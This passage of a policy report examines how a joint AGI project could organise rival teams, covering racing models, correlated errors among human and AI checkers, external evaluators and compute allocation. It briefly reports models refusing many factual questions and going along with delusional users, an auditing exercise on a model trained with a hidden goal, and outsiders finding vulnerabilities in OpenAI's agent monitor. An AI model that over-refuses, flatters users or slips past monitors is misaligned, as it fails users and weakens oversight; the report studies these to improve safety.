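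A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose a project divides 90 researchers equally between its teams, and each researcher works on either speed or safety. A team's chance of winning is its share of the project's speed researchers, and the chance that its model is safe is the share of its own researchers who work on safety. If a team gains only by winning with a safe model, two teams will each put 15 of their 45 researchers on speed, or 30 in all. The total rises to 36 with three teams and 40 with five. But if the losers received three quarters of the winner's reward, five teams would put only 15 researchers on speed in total.

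The assumption of a fixed pool suits a joint project better than an industry. A company that falls behind can ask investors for more money, but the teams in a project share what the member governments have agreed to pay.

Other assumptions fit a single project less well. Companies decide for themselves how much to spend on safety, while a project's leaders could set a minimum and check that teams kept to it. They could also make the teams share their safety research, so that one team's work protected the others. And they would choose the number of teams and the size of the prize, which the market determines in an industry.

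Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms. Below it, the value of reaching AGI outweighs the risk for the firms, and giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer as well as faster. Above it, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, and extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Researchers in a joint project could reason the same way, since one who thinks the whole project is moving too fast would be no safer in a quieter job.

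The finding suggests that a joint project with two well-funded teams could be safer than one with six poorly funded teams and the same total budget. But the critical number depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, so a project can't look it up.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Developers may race because the first to arrive wins a prize, or because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two reasons. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each of several labs chooses how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all the labs.

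Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less the labs value a reward that comes a month later), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs and Gan's other values, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept the month in return for a reduction of only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the second part of the formula, which describes the contest.

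Leaders of a joint project could lower κ by making the decision between teams depend less on who finished first, and lower π by making the winner's prize a smaller part of what everybody receives. The table shows some of Gan's results.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
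| Three racing labs, head starts matter half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |
| One common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

These figures come from a scenario and don't measure real labs. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on research, and then chose the value of κ that produced this result. How much the contest matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize for speed first closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all of the danger that its own research creates, removing the prize closes only about 39% of the gap. The prize matters a great deal in either case, and Gan's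 average of the two is 65%.

Requiring labs to use more of their compute for safety helps less than one might expect. When Gan made every lab use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing fell only to about 54%, partly because the labs put more of their remaining compute into research. The same could happen in a project that protects its safety budget but still gives everything to the fastest team.

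Gan's most useful result for a joint project is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would advance together, so no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Companies can't easily publish this way because foreign rivals would read the findings too, but teams in one project could share everything internally.

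Sharing discoveries might still leave a contest for credit, since a project could promote the person who made a discovery even if every team used it the next day. Gan also points out that a delay in publishing would bring back part of the contest, and a team hoping to win would have a strong incentive to delay.

One team slowing down to set an example wouldn't be enough either, so a rule for all the teams is safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to doing so. But Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, and that when the prize is small they may even speed up in response to a little restraint.

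### Rival teams inside technology companies

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, has used this kind of rivalry for years and calls it horse racing. In October 2010 Allen Zhang, who ran a small office in Guangzhou, warned Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, that somebody else might take over mobile messaging. Ma told him to start work on an app at once. Teams in Shenzhen and Chengdu also worked on messaging apps, according to IMD's *The Panic That Built WeChat’s $700 Billion Super-App* (2026). Zhang's team of ten had 70 days to build WeChat, which came out in January 2011.

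The three teams lived in the same hotel but didn't communicate, and Jiemian's *The rise of China's super app* describes the atmosphere as tense. Ma has called internal competition a necessary driver of innovation, and at one point Tencent had at least four music apps and three businesses working on virtual reality, as NZ Herald reported. Losing products sometimes survived. QQ, the older messaging service that WeChat competed with, kept hundreds of millions of users.

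Internal rivalry made Tencent's groups reluctant to share data, ideas and even code. Once WeChat had more than a billion users, managers told staff that groups "doing their own thing" had to change, according to Chen and Deng in *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat*. One senior manager gave the company three to five years to learn to cooperate.

The rivalry continued in 2026. 时代财经's *腾讯“赛马”走到大模型十字路口* (2026) describes two Tencent teams that each train their own base models. Hunyuan, the company's main AI group, is trying to reach AGI, while the WeChat team is building cheaper models called WeLM for its own app. Tencent says the two have different purposes, but they compete for chips, and WeChat is developing a model with 617 billion parameters, about twice as many as Hunyuan's Hy3. One reason for the duplication is more about control over data than about winning. A person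 familiar with the matter said Zhang would never give a model he didn't control access to WeChat users' private messages.

In late July, Tencent merged Hunyuan's language model department with its department for multimodal models, which also handle images and sound. Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026) reported more staff changes less than a month later.

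Tencent's history is good evidence that rivalry survives inside one company with one chief executive, and that it can stop teams from sharing even when leaders ask them to. It is much weaker evidence about safety. None of these accounts describes a team that skipped safety tests to beat another team. The best-known contest was over a messaging app, which even if rushed can't do the kind of harm that people fear from frontier AI. People also tell the story because WeChat succeeded, so they hear less about the internal contests that wasted money.

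The American cases support the same conclusion. When Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, its leaders complained that ideas and compute had been divided, but they didn't describe a race to skip tests. At Meta, a research laboratory called FAIR built the first Llama model, and a product group took over later versions. In 2025, after Llama 4's disappointing reception, Meta put its AI groups into one division and soon split that division into four parts with different jobs. Companies reorganise for many reasons, but both Google and Meta stopped having two groups with overlapping goals.

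These companies have never had to choose between teams under the conditions that worry Armstrong and colleagues: a powerful AI model, a close contest and a dangerous shortcut. So the theoretical models are good reason to expect a race inside a joint project if the winner takes everything, while the evidence from companies mostly shows that rival teams duplicate work and keep things from each other.

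### Stopping everybody at once

OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are the best evidence that one management can stop its own work. OpenAI's leaders ordered the pauses themselves, whereas an industry-wide pause would have needed a treaty or a regulator. If the teams in a joint project answered to one leadership, it could end a race between them without asking any team to stop first.

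However, OpenAI paused after a public incident, when continuing would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. It is less clear whether its leaders would have paused over a worrying result that only their own testers had seen. The pauses also show only that somebody could overrule OpenAI's internal teams, not that those teams were free of rivalry.

A project of several governments would find it harder to pause a team, because pausing a national team raises the same difficulty as closing one. The team's government might also suspect that the pause was meant to help another country's team catch up. OpenAI could resume whenever its own leaders were satisfied, while a joint project's members would have to agree on when it was safe to restart, and a government that wanted to leave could use the delay as an excuse.

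The project would also have to decide which teams to pause when one of them finds a dangerous flaw in its model. If the leaders pause only that team, it loses ground for having been honest, and the other teams learn to keep quiet about flaws. Pausing every comparable training run until the project knows whether the other models share the flaw would remove that penalty. It would leave more compute idle and annoy the teams that had done nothing wrong, but their models might well have the same flaw without their knowing it.

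## Whether separate teams catch each other's mistakes

A second team helps catch mistakes only if it notices ones the first team misses. Two teams that read the same papers and train their models on the same data may overlook the same things. The second check would then make the project's leaders more confident without making the project much safer.

### Two checkers and one fault

Suppose two teams each miss a fault in a model with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². Statisticians describe how far two yes-or-no events go together with a correlation, r, which is 0 when the events are unrelated and 1 when they always happen together. The chance that both teams miss the fault is then

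p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each team has a 10% chance of missing a fault and their misses are uncorrelated, both teams miss it 1% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, they both miss it 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of the time.

| Correlation (r) | Both teams miss the fault | Second team misses a fault that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
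| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

In an earlier example, we assumed that rival teams catch half of the faulty safety methods that the project's tests miss. If the tests and the rivals each miss a fifth of all faulty methods, this assumption implies a correlation (r) of about 0.38 between their misses.

A less skilled checker can be more useful than one very similar to the first team. If the first team misses 10% of faults, a second team that misses 30% independently of the first leaves only 3% undetected. A second team that also misses 10%, but whose misses have a correlation (r) of 0.5 with the first team's, leaves 5.5%.

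How strongly the teams' mistakes correlate also depends on the kind of mistake. Two teams might make unrelated coding errors but share a wrong belief about which tests reveal a deceptive model. The shared beliefs are probably more dangerous than the coding errors.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried for decades to improve reliability by using separate teams. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently.

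*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, received the same specification for a simple missile defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

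Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed always involved programs from both universities, so separating the students geographically didn't help much. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that the problem itself caused many of the shared mistakes.

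Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages were used to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points,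 although a smaller one is sometimes enough.

Using a different company's tool made identical failures only a little less common. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those written with different tools.

Voting still made the programs more reliable. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases, and groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The vote was wrong when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and the worst groups failed on 419 cases. Separate teams are therefore better at removing one team's blunders than at removing mistakes the whole field makes.

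A joint project can't easily measure how independent its teams are on the most serious faults. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, because the failures are too rare to count. Catastrophic flaws in AI models are hopefully rare too.

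### Language models make similar mistakes

AI models will do much of the checking in an AI project, since they can read far more code and transcripts than people can. Whether the models tend to make the same mistakes therefore matters as much as whether the teams do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On questions from HELM, a public ranking of models run by Stanford University, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On another ranking, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

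Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for a joint project, because its teams would all be building models near the frontier.

These figures have limits. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so any two test-takers would pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so their 60% isn't a value of r. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite unlike searching for a hidden flaw in a model.

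*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring r. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. If misses in safety testing followed the same pattern, two AI checkers that each missed 10% of faults would both miss about 8%, while two human checkers with the same miss rate would both miss 2% to 4%. This is only a rough guide, because forecasting errors are numbers rather than missed faults.

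Models also tend to overrate models similar to themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Meta model 67% of the time, although the Meta model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%. A national team that used its own model to judge everybody's work might therefore favour its own side without meaning to.

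Taking a vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote overrode a correct answer on about 14% of all questions.

This is an argument against a joint project approving a model because most of its reviewers liked it. One reviewer's objection may be the most valuable result of the review. Swedish railway engineers followed a similar principle when they had two programs control the same signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

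There is some evidence that a second review by a different model does help. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) covered 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, generated by Claude Opus 4.6 and planted with 150 errors in total. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A smaller, cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude. The paper is a single-author preprint, and part of its data lacks the models' original output.

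Requiring the checkers to use different methods can help too. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned programming tasks into precise logical statements. When two attempts were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10.1% of the time if they used the same formal language and 5.7% of the time if they used different ones. On a second benchmark, the rate fell only from 25.2% to 21.9%.

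### What teams can safely share

A base model is the most dangerous thing for teams to share, because every team that builds on it inherits its flaws. Those teams can still check each other's later training, but someone outside those teams has to check the base model itself.

Sharing data is nearly as risky. If an attacker plants false documents in a shared dataset, all the models learn from them. The teams could filter the same raw text separately, which costs much less than each collecting their own data and may catch some of the same problems.

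Staff are harder to separate, but a project could at least bar people from reviewing a model they helped build in the previous year. It should also give different teams different AI reviewers. If three teams all use the same model to look for flaws in their code, a single reviewer does much of the checking for all three.

In the previous section's models, teams raced less when they shared their results, at least if the winner's reward was small. But sharing also makes their mistakes more alike. The project can get most of the benefits of both sharing and independent work by having each team write down its findings before it sees anyone else's, and then letting the teams share everything.

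### The Event Horizon Telescope

Astronomers used this method to make the first picture of a black hole. In April 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories around the world, observed the centre of the galaxy M87. The observatories recorded only part of the information needed for a picture, so many different pictures could have fitted the data. The researchers expected a ring and worried that their expectation might lead them to produce one.

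In 2018 the collaboration divided its image makers into four teams, which worked for about seven weeks without discussing their results. Two teams used a method that radio astronomers had relied on since the 1970s, and the other two used newer methods that search for the picture that best fits the data under certain assumptions. When the teams compared their images, all four showed a ring of about the same size that was brighter on its southern side.

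The collaboration then tested its software on simulated data. Some of the simulated objects were rings, but others were a plain disc or a pair of bright spots, to check that the methods wouldn't draw a ring where there was none.

All four teams started from the same observations, so they could not have found a fault in the telescopes by comparing pictures. The collaboration later released its data, which allowed people with no stake in the picture to test it. Several outside groups recovered the ring. A group in Japan led by Makoto Miyoshi argued that the ring was an artefact of the method, and the collaboration rejected that analysis.

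A joint AI project could copy the simulated-data step by planting flaws in small models and asking its checking teams to find them. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 when they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave four teams three days to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a project that ran the exercise regularly could learn how often each team misses a planted flaw and whether the teams miss the same ones. That would give it rough values for p and r, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

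### ATLAS, CMS and the W boson

Physicists at CERN have kept two teams apart for much longer. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Each has its own magnets, instruments, software and team of thousands of physicists, and each team normally keeps its results to itself until it has finished its analysis. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle of about the same mass, the Higgs boson. The agreement between two different detectors helped convince other physicists quickly.

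Agreement doesn't always mean both teams are right. In December 2015 both saw a small excess of photon pairs that hinted at another new particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The excess didn't appear in the following year's data, so both teams had probably seen similar random fluctuations.

Measurements of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, show what separate teams can do when one result stands out. In April 2022 the CDF team at Fermilab, near Chicago, published the most precise one so far, using data from an accelerator that had closed in 2011. The result was 80,433.5 MeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), with an uncertainty of 9.4, while the standard theory predicted about 80,357. If CDF was right, the theory was incomplete. The team had hidden the result from itself until it finished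 the analysis, so it couldn't have nudged the number towards the answer it wanted.

Other teams then tested the CDF result with different detectors. ATLAS reanalysed its older data in 2023 and got 80,360 MeV. CMS got 80,360.2 MeV in 2024, with an uncertainty almost as small as CDF's. A joint working group concluded that the CDF result was very hard to reconcile with the others. Most physicists now suspect an error in the CDF measurement, but nobody had identified one when CMS announced its result.

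Hiding the number protected CDF from wishful thinking, but not from a flaw in its instruments or assumptions, if that was the problem. Only other detectors could test for such a flaw. The teams still share some theory, including estimates of how particles move inside the proton, so a mistake in that theory could affect them all.

A joint AI project may have less time to settle a disagreement than physicists had with the W boson. CMS announced its measurement almost two and a half years after CDF's, and nobody was in danger in the meantime. The project's board might have only weeks to decide whether to believe one team's warning about a model that two other teams consider safe. It could also treat the two possible errors differently, since wrongly believing the warning would lose some time, while wrongly dismissing it could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

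### When more checkers make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University who studies nuclear accidents, argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. He gave three main reasons. The extra guards may fail for the same reason as the existing ones, or one of them may be a thief. People may do less when they know that others are also responsible. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

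An example of the second problem occurred in August 2007, when US airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have noticed, but each failed to make the required checks. The last check before take-off covered only the missiles under one wing, which were unarmed. For about a day and a half, nobody knew that the warheads were missing.

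Even a little reliance on each other can cancel the benefit of a second team. Suppose one careful team misses 10% of faults, but when the project adds another, each relies on the other a little and both start to miss 20%. If r is 0.5, the joint-miss formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of faults missed by both teams, which is worse than the 10% missed by one careful team.

Sagan's third reason, that backups can encourage people to take more risks, may be the most serious for AI. A joint project's board might approve a larger training run because two teams had reviewed the last model, even though both reviews used similar tests. Some NASA managers made a similar mistake when they took comfort from a backup seal on the space shuttle's booster rockets. Cold weather stopped both seals from working on the day Challenger was lost.

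Other researchers have defended redundancy. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between government agencies is often useful, because any one of them can fail. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people constantly check each other's work and serious accidents are surprisingly rare. Sagan wanted organisations to consider how redundancy could fail before adding more of it, but he didn't claim that it always fails.

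Much also depends on how the checkers' decisions combine, as Larry Heimann, another political scientist, argued in 1993 about Challenger. If every checker must approve a launch, extra checkers make a wrong launch less likely and a needless delay more likely. If any one of them can approve it, the effects are reversed. Suppose three teams each wrongly object to 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent. Requiring all three to approve would then delay about 14% of safe models. That many delays seems tolerable before a dangerous training run, but probably not before every small update.

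The project can also reduce the temptation to rely on others by giving each team particular faults to look for, making each sign its own findings, and occasionally planting a flaw to see who reports it. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate risk-monitoring team would help in a similar way, because monitoring is its only job and it can't assume that the builders have done it.

### Developers testing each other's models

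In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. It was the first public exercise of this kind between leading AI companies. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's. They published the results in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI found different weaknesses when they tested each other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models on most tests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but got more wrong. The companies had presumably made different choices about how uncertain a model should be before it declines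 to answer, and neither would have seen the contrast so clearly by testing only its own models.

Anthropic found that models from both companies sometimes went along with users who appeared to have delusions. Each company could have examined its own models for years and concluded that this was normal for chatbots. Anthropic noticed the fault because it had a test for it, but neither company could find a shared fault that nobody had thought to test for.

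The exercise was useful, but the models were already on sale, so no result could have delayed a release, and neither company could examine the other's weights or training data. Rivalry also interfered. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a commercial dispute, though it said it would still allow safety testing. A joint project could do much better by giving testers full access before the gate, as the American weapons laboratories do when they review each other's designs.

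### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the companies began to give outsiders more of this access. From February to March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR also reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded. Anthropic's staff might have seen the same weakness, but an outsider could say so in public.

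After incidents over the summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary White House document on 29 September, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

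Two of the resulting arrangements are detailed enough to compare. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms between OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluator.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or signed | 15 October | 16 November |
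| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block a report but can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
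| What evaluators can say about removals | METR can publicly object that they went too far | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI signed agreements with three other organisations on the same day. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's safety tests are. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

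Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain people, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He is a critic of the company, but the published terms support his point that the scope is narrow. METR had asked for a broader study of misbehaviour than it got.

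A company's staff may also hesitate to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

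Financial ties raise a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to commercial ties of this kind in an open letter. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research* page. METR is the only organisation so far at the highest of Anthropic's three access levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

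There is already some evidence that outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Two people found these quickly in a system that OpenAI had strong reasons to get right, which suggests that its own staff shared some blind spots.

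However, the companies are turning to the same few evaluators. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in METR's methods could leave the same fault undetected at both. Anthropic keeps the embedded METR team's work from METR's other staff, which protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for those staff to spot the team's mistakes. A joint project that hired METR alone would have the same problem. It would do better to have at least two checking teams that develop their tests separately, with one from outside this small group.

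Anthropic usually withholds its models' architecture from evaluators, partly because they may also work for its competitors. A joint project would have less reason to do this, and could give its checking teams everything the builders have while limiting how many people see it.

Better access won't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings tested. If each of two checking teams misses half of the serious faults, both miss 25% of them when their mistakes are unrelated, and 37.5% when the correlation between their mistakes (r) is 0.5. Making the teams independent would therefore lower the share both miss from 37.5% to 25%, but only better tests can lower it further.

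## Rules for budgets and compute

Checking teams use the same chips as the teams they check. Running thousands of tests on a frontier model takes compute, and so does training small models with planted flaws. Every GPU-hour given to the checkers is one the builders can't use, so the rules for dividing compute affect both how hard the teams race and how well they are checked.

Teams also need money for salaries and data, but compute is harder to manage. A project can usually spend March's unspent money in April, but it can't recover the hours a chip sat idle in March. A project that holds compute back until a team has earned it must therefore also have a rule for who uses the chips in the meantime.

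In this example, a project has 100 units of compute for each six-month round of work. A checking team gets 10 units, and three building teams split the other 90 equally in the first round. The table shows how four rules might divide the 90 units in the next round.

| Rule | First team | Second team | Third team | Gain from moving from second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
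| Part equal, part by capability rank | 35 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| All by capability rank | 45 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Winner takes everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

### Shares that don't depend on results

With equal shares, a team gains no compute by skipping tests to look better, but it also gains none by doing good work. A team that falls badly behind can keep using a third of the chips for years.

Equal shares can still tempt teams to cheat. If leaders notice that a team has left chips idle, they may cut its share, so teams will run pointless jobs at the end of each round to look busy. A group could also try to register as two teams. If one of three teams sharing 90 units did this, each of the four resulting teams would get 22.5 units, and the group that split would get 45 instead of 30. The project's leaders therefore have to decide what counts as a team.

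National teams are more likely to want shares in proportion to what their governments pay. Proportional shares also remove the reward for skipping tests and give parliaments a reason to pay. But they invite members to exaggerate their contributions if each member values its own, much as each ITER member works out the cost of its own parts. A country might count old chips as new, or promise 30 units of chips that run only 60% of the time and so supply 18 units. The project could avoid most of this by running a standard training job on every machine and crediting each country only with the work its machines completed.

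Paying for shares can also lead governments to try to outspend each other, with each buying more compute for its team when that team is losing. The richest member would then have the largest team, whether or not it was the best, and that team would be the best prepared to leave the project and continue alone.

### Ranking teams by capability

A project worried about an outside rival will want to give most of its compute to the team with the strongest model. In the example, the second-place team would gain 15 units by moving into first, 1.5 times what it already has.

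Suppose the second team would stay second if it ran all its tests, but has a 40% chance of coming first if it skips some. If nobody notices, it can expect 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 30 = 36 units instead of 30. If the checkers notice, the project moves it to last place and it gets 15. Skipping tests therefore raises its expected allocation unless the checkers catch it at least 29% of the time (6 ÷ 21).

A flatter ranking doesn't help much by itself. When the shares are 35, 30 and 25, the gain from coming first is smaller, but so is the penalty for coming last, and the checkers still have to catch 29% of skipped tests. If the project instead cuts any team caught skipping tests to 15 units, whatever its rank, they need to catch only about 12%. The flatter ranking does reduce enmity between the first and third teams, from 0.67 to 0.29.

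Allocating compute by ranking also favours teams that win early, because compute helps teams build better models. A team with 45 units has three times as much as a team with 15, which will probably help it win the next ranking too. Teams would therefore have the strongest reason to cut corners in the first round, when the project knows least about how to catch them. Keeping the shares equal for the first two or three rounds would reduce that pressure.

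Teams can also raise their scores without improving their models much, by training on questions that resemble the project's tests or neglecting abilities that the tests don't cover. It would help if the checking team wrote the tests and kept them secret until scoring day. The project should rank only models that pass the safety tests. If it added safety points to a capability score instead, a team could make up for poor safety with high capability.

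The project could also give teams no credit for capability above a ceiling, like the one both governments raise together in *Introducing Plan A*. A team at the ceiling would then win no extra compute by going beyond it.

### Leaving it to the leaders

An experienced research director can sometimes recognise a good idea before it has produced results, which no formula can do. Leaders can also reassign chips within a day when an experiment goes unexpectedly well. But if leaders decide case by case, teams gain by agreeing with them and being good at asking for resources.

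The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that before the 2023 merger with DeepMind, Google Brain researchers each received credits to buy chips in an internal system whose prices moved with demand. Some pooled their credits. A system like this lets people try an idea without first persuading a director, but it scatters compute across many small projects when a frontier model needs thousands of chips at once. A joint project that used one should forbid its checking teams to sell their chip hours to the builders, as they might if they were short of money or staff.

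DeepMind had a more top-down structure. The Star also quotes Tom McGrath, a former Google researcher, who said leading labs reward people who join the big training run with "compute and promo" and give no chips to those who don't. McGrath left Google in 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), which ran the same article, so he saw little of the merged organisation.

Google's researchers also compete with its customers for chips. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips its own*, citing CNBC, reports that researchers can't get enough chips for ambitious projects while Google's cloud business sells the same chips to outsiders. Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* adds that the Gemini team and the cloud business used to fight for compute. A joint project would face a similar conflict once its member countries wanted to use its models, because running a model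 for millions of people takes a lot of chips. Unless the founders decide how much compute to keep for research, the building teams and the checkers will have to share what is left after users are served.

OpenAI's disputes over compute are better documented. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a report from the Financial Times, describes how researchers there apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that in the preceding months, executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models or gave them too little to test their ideas. Staff on the image and video models felt neglected.

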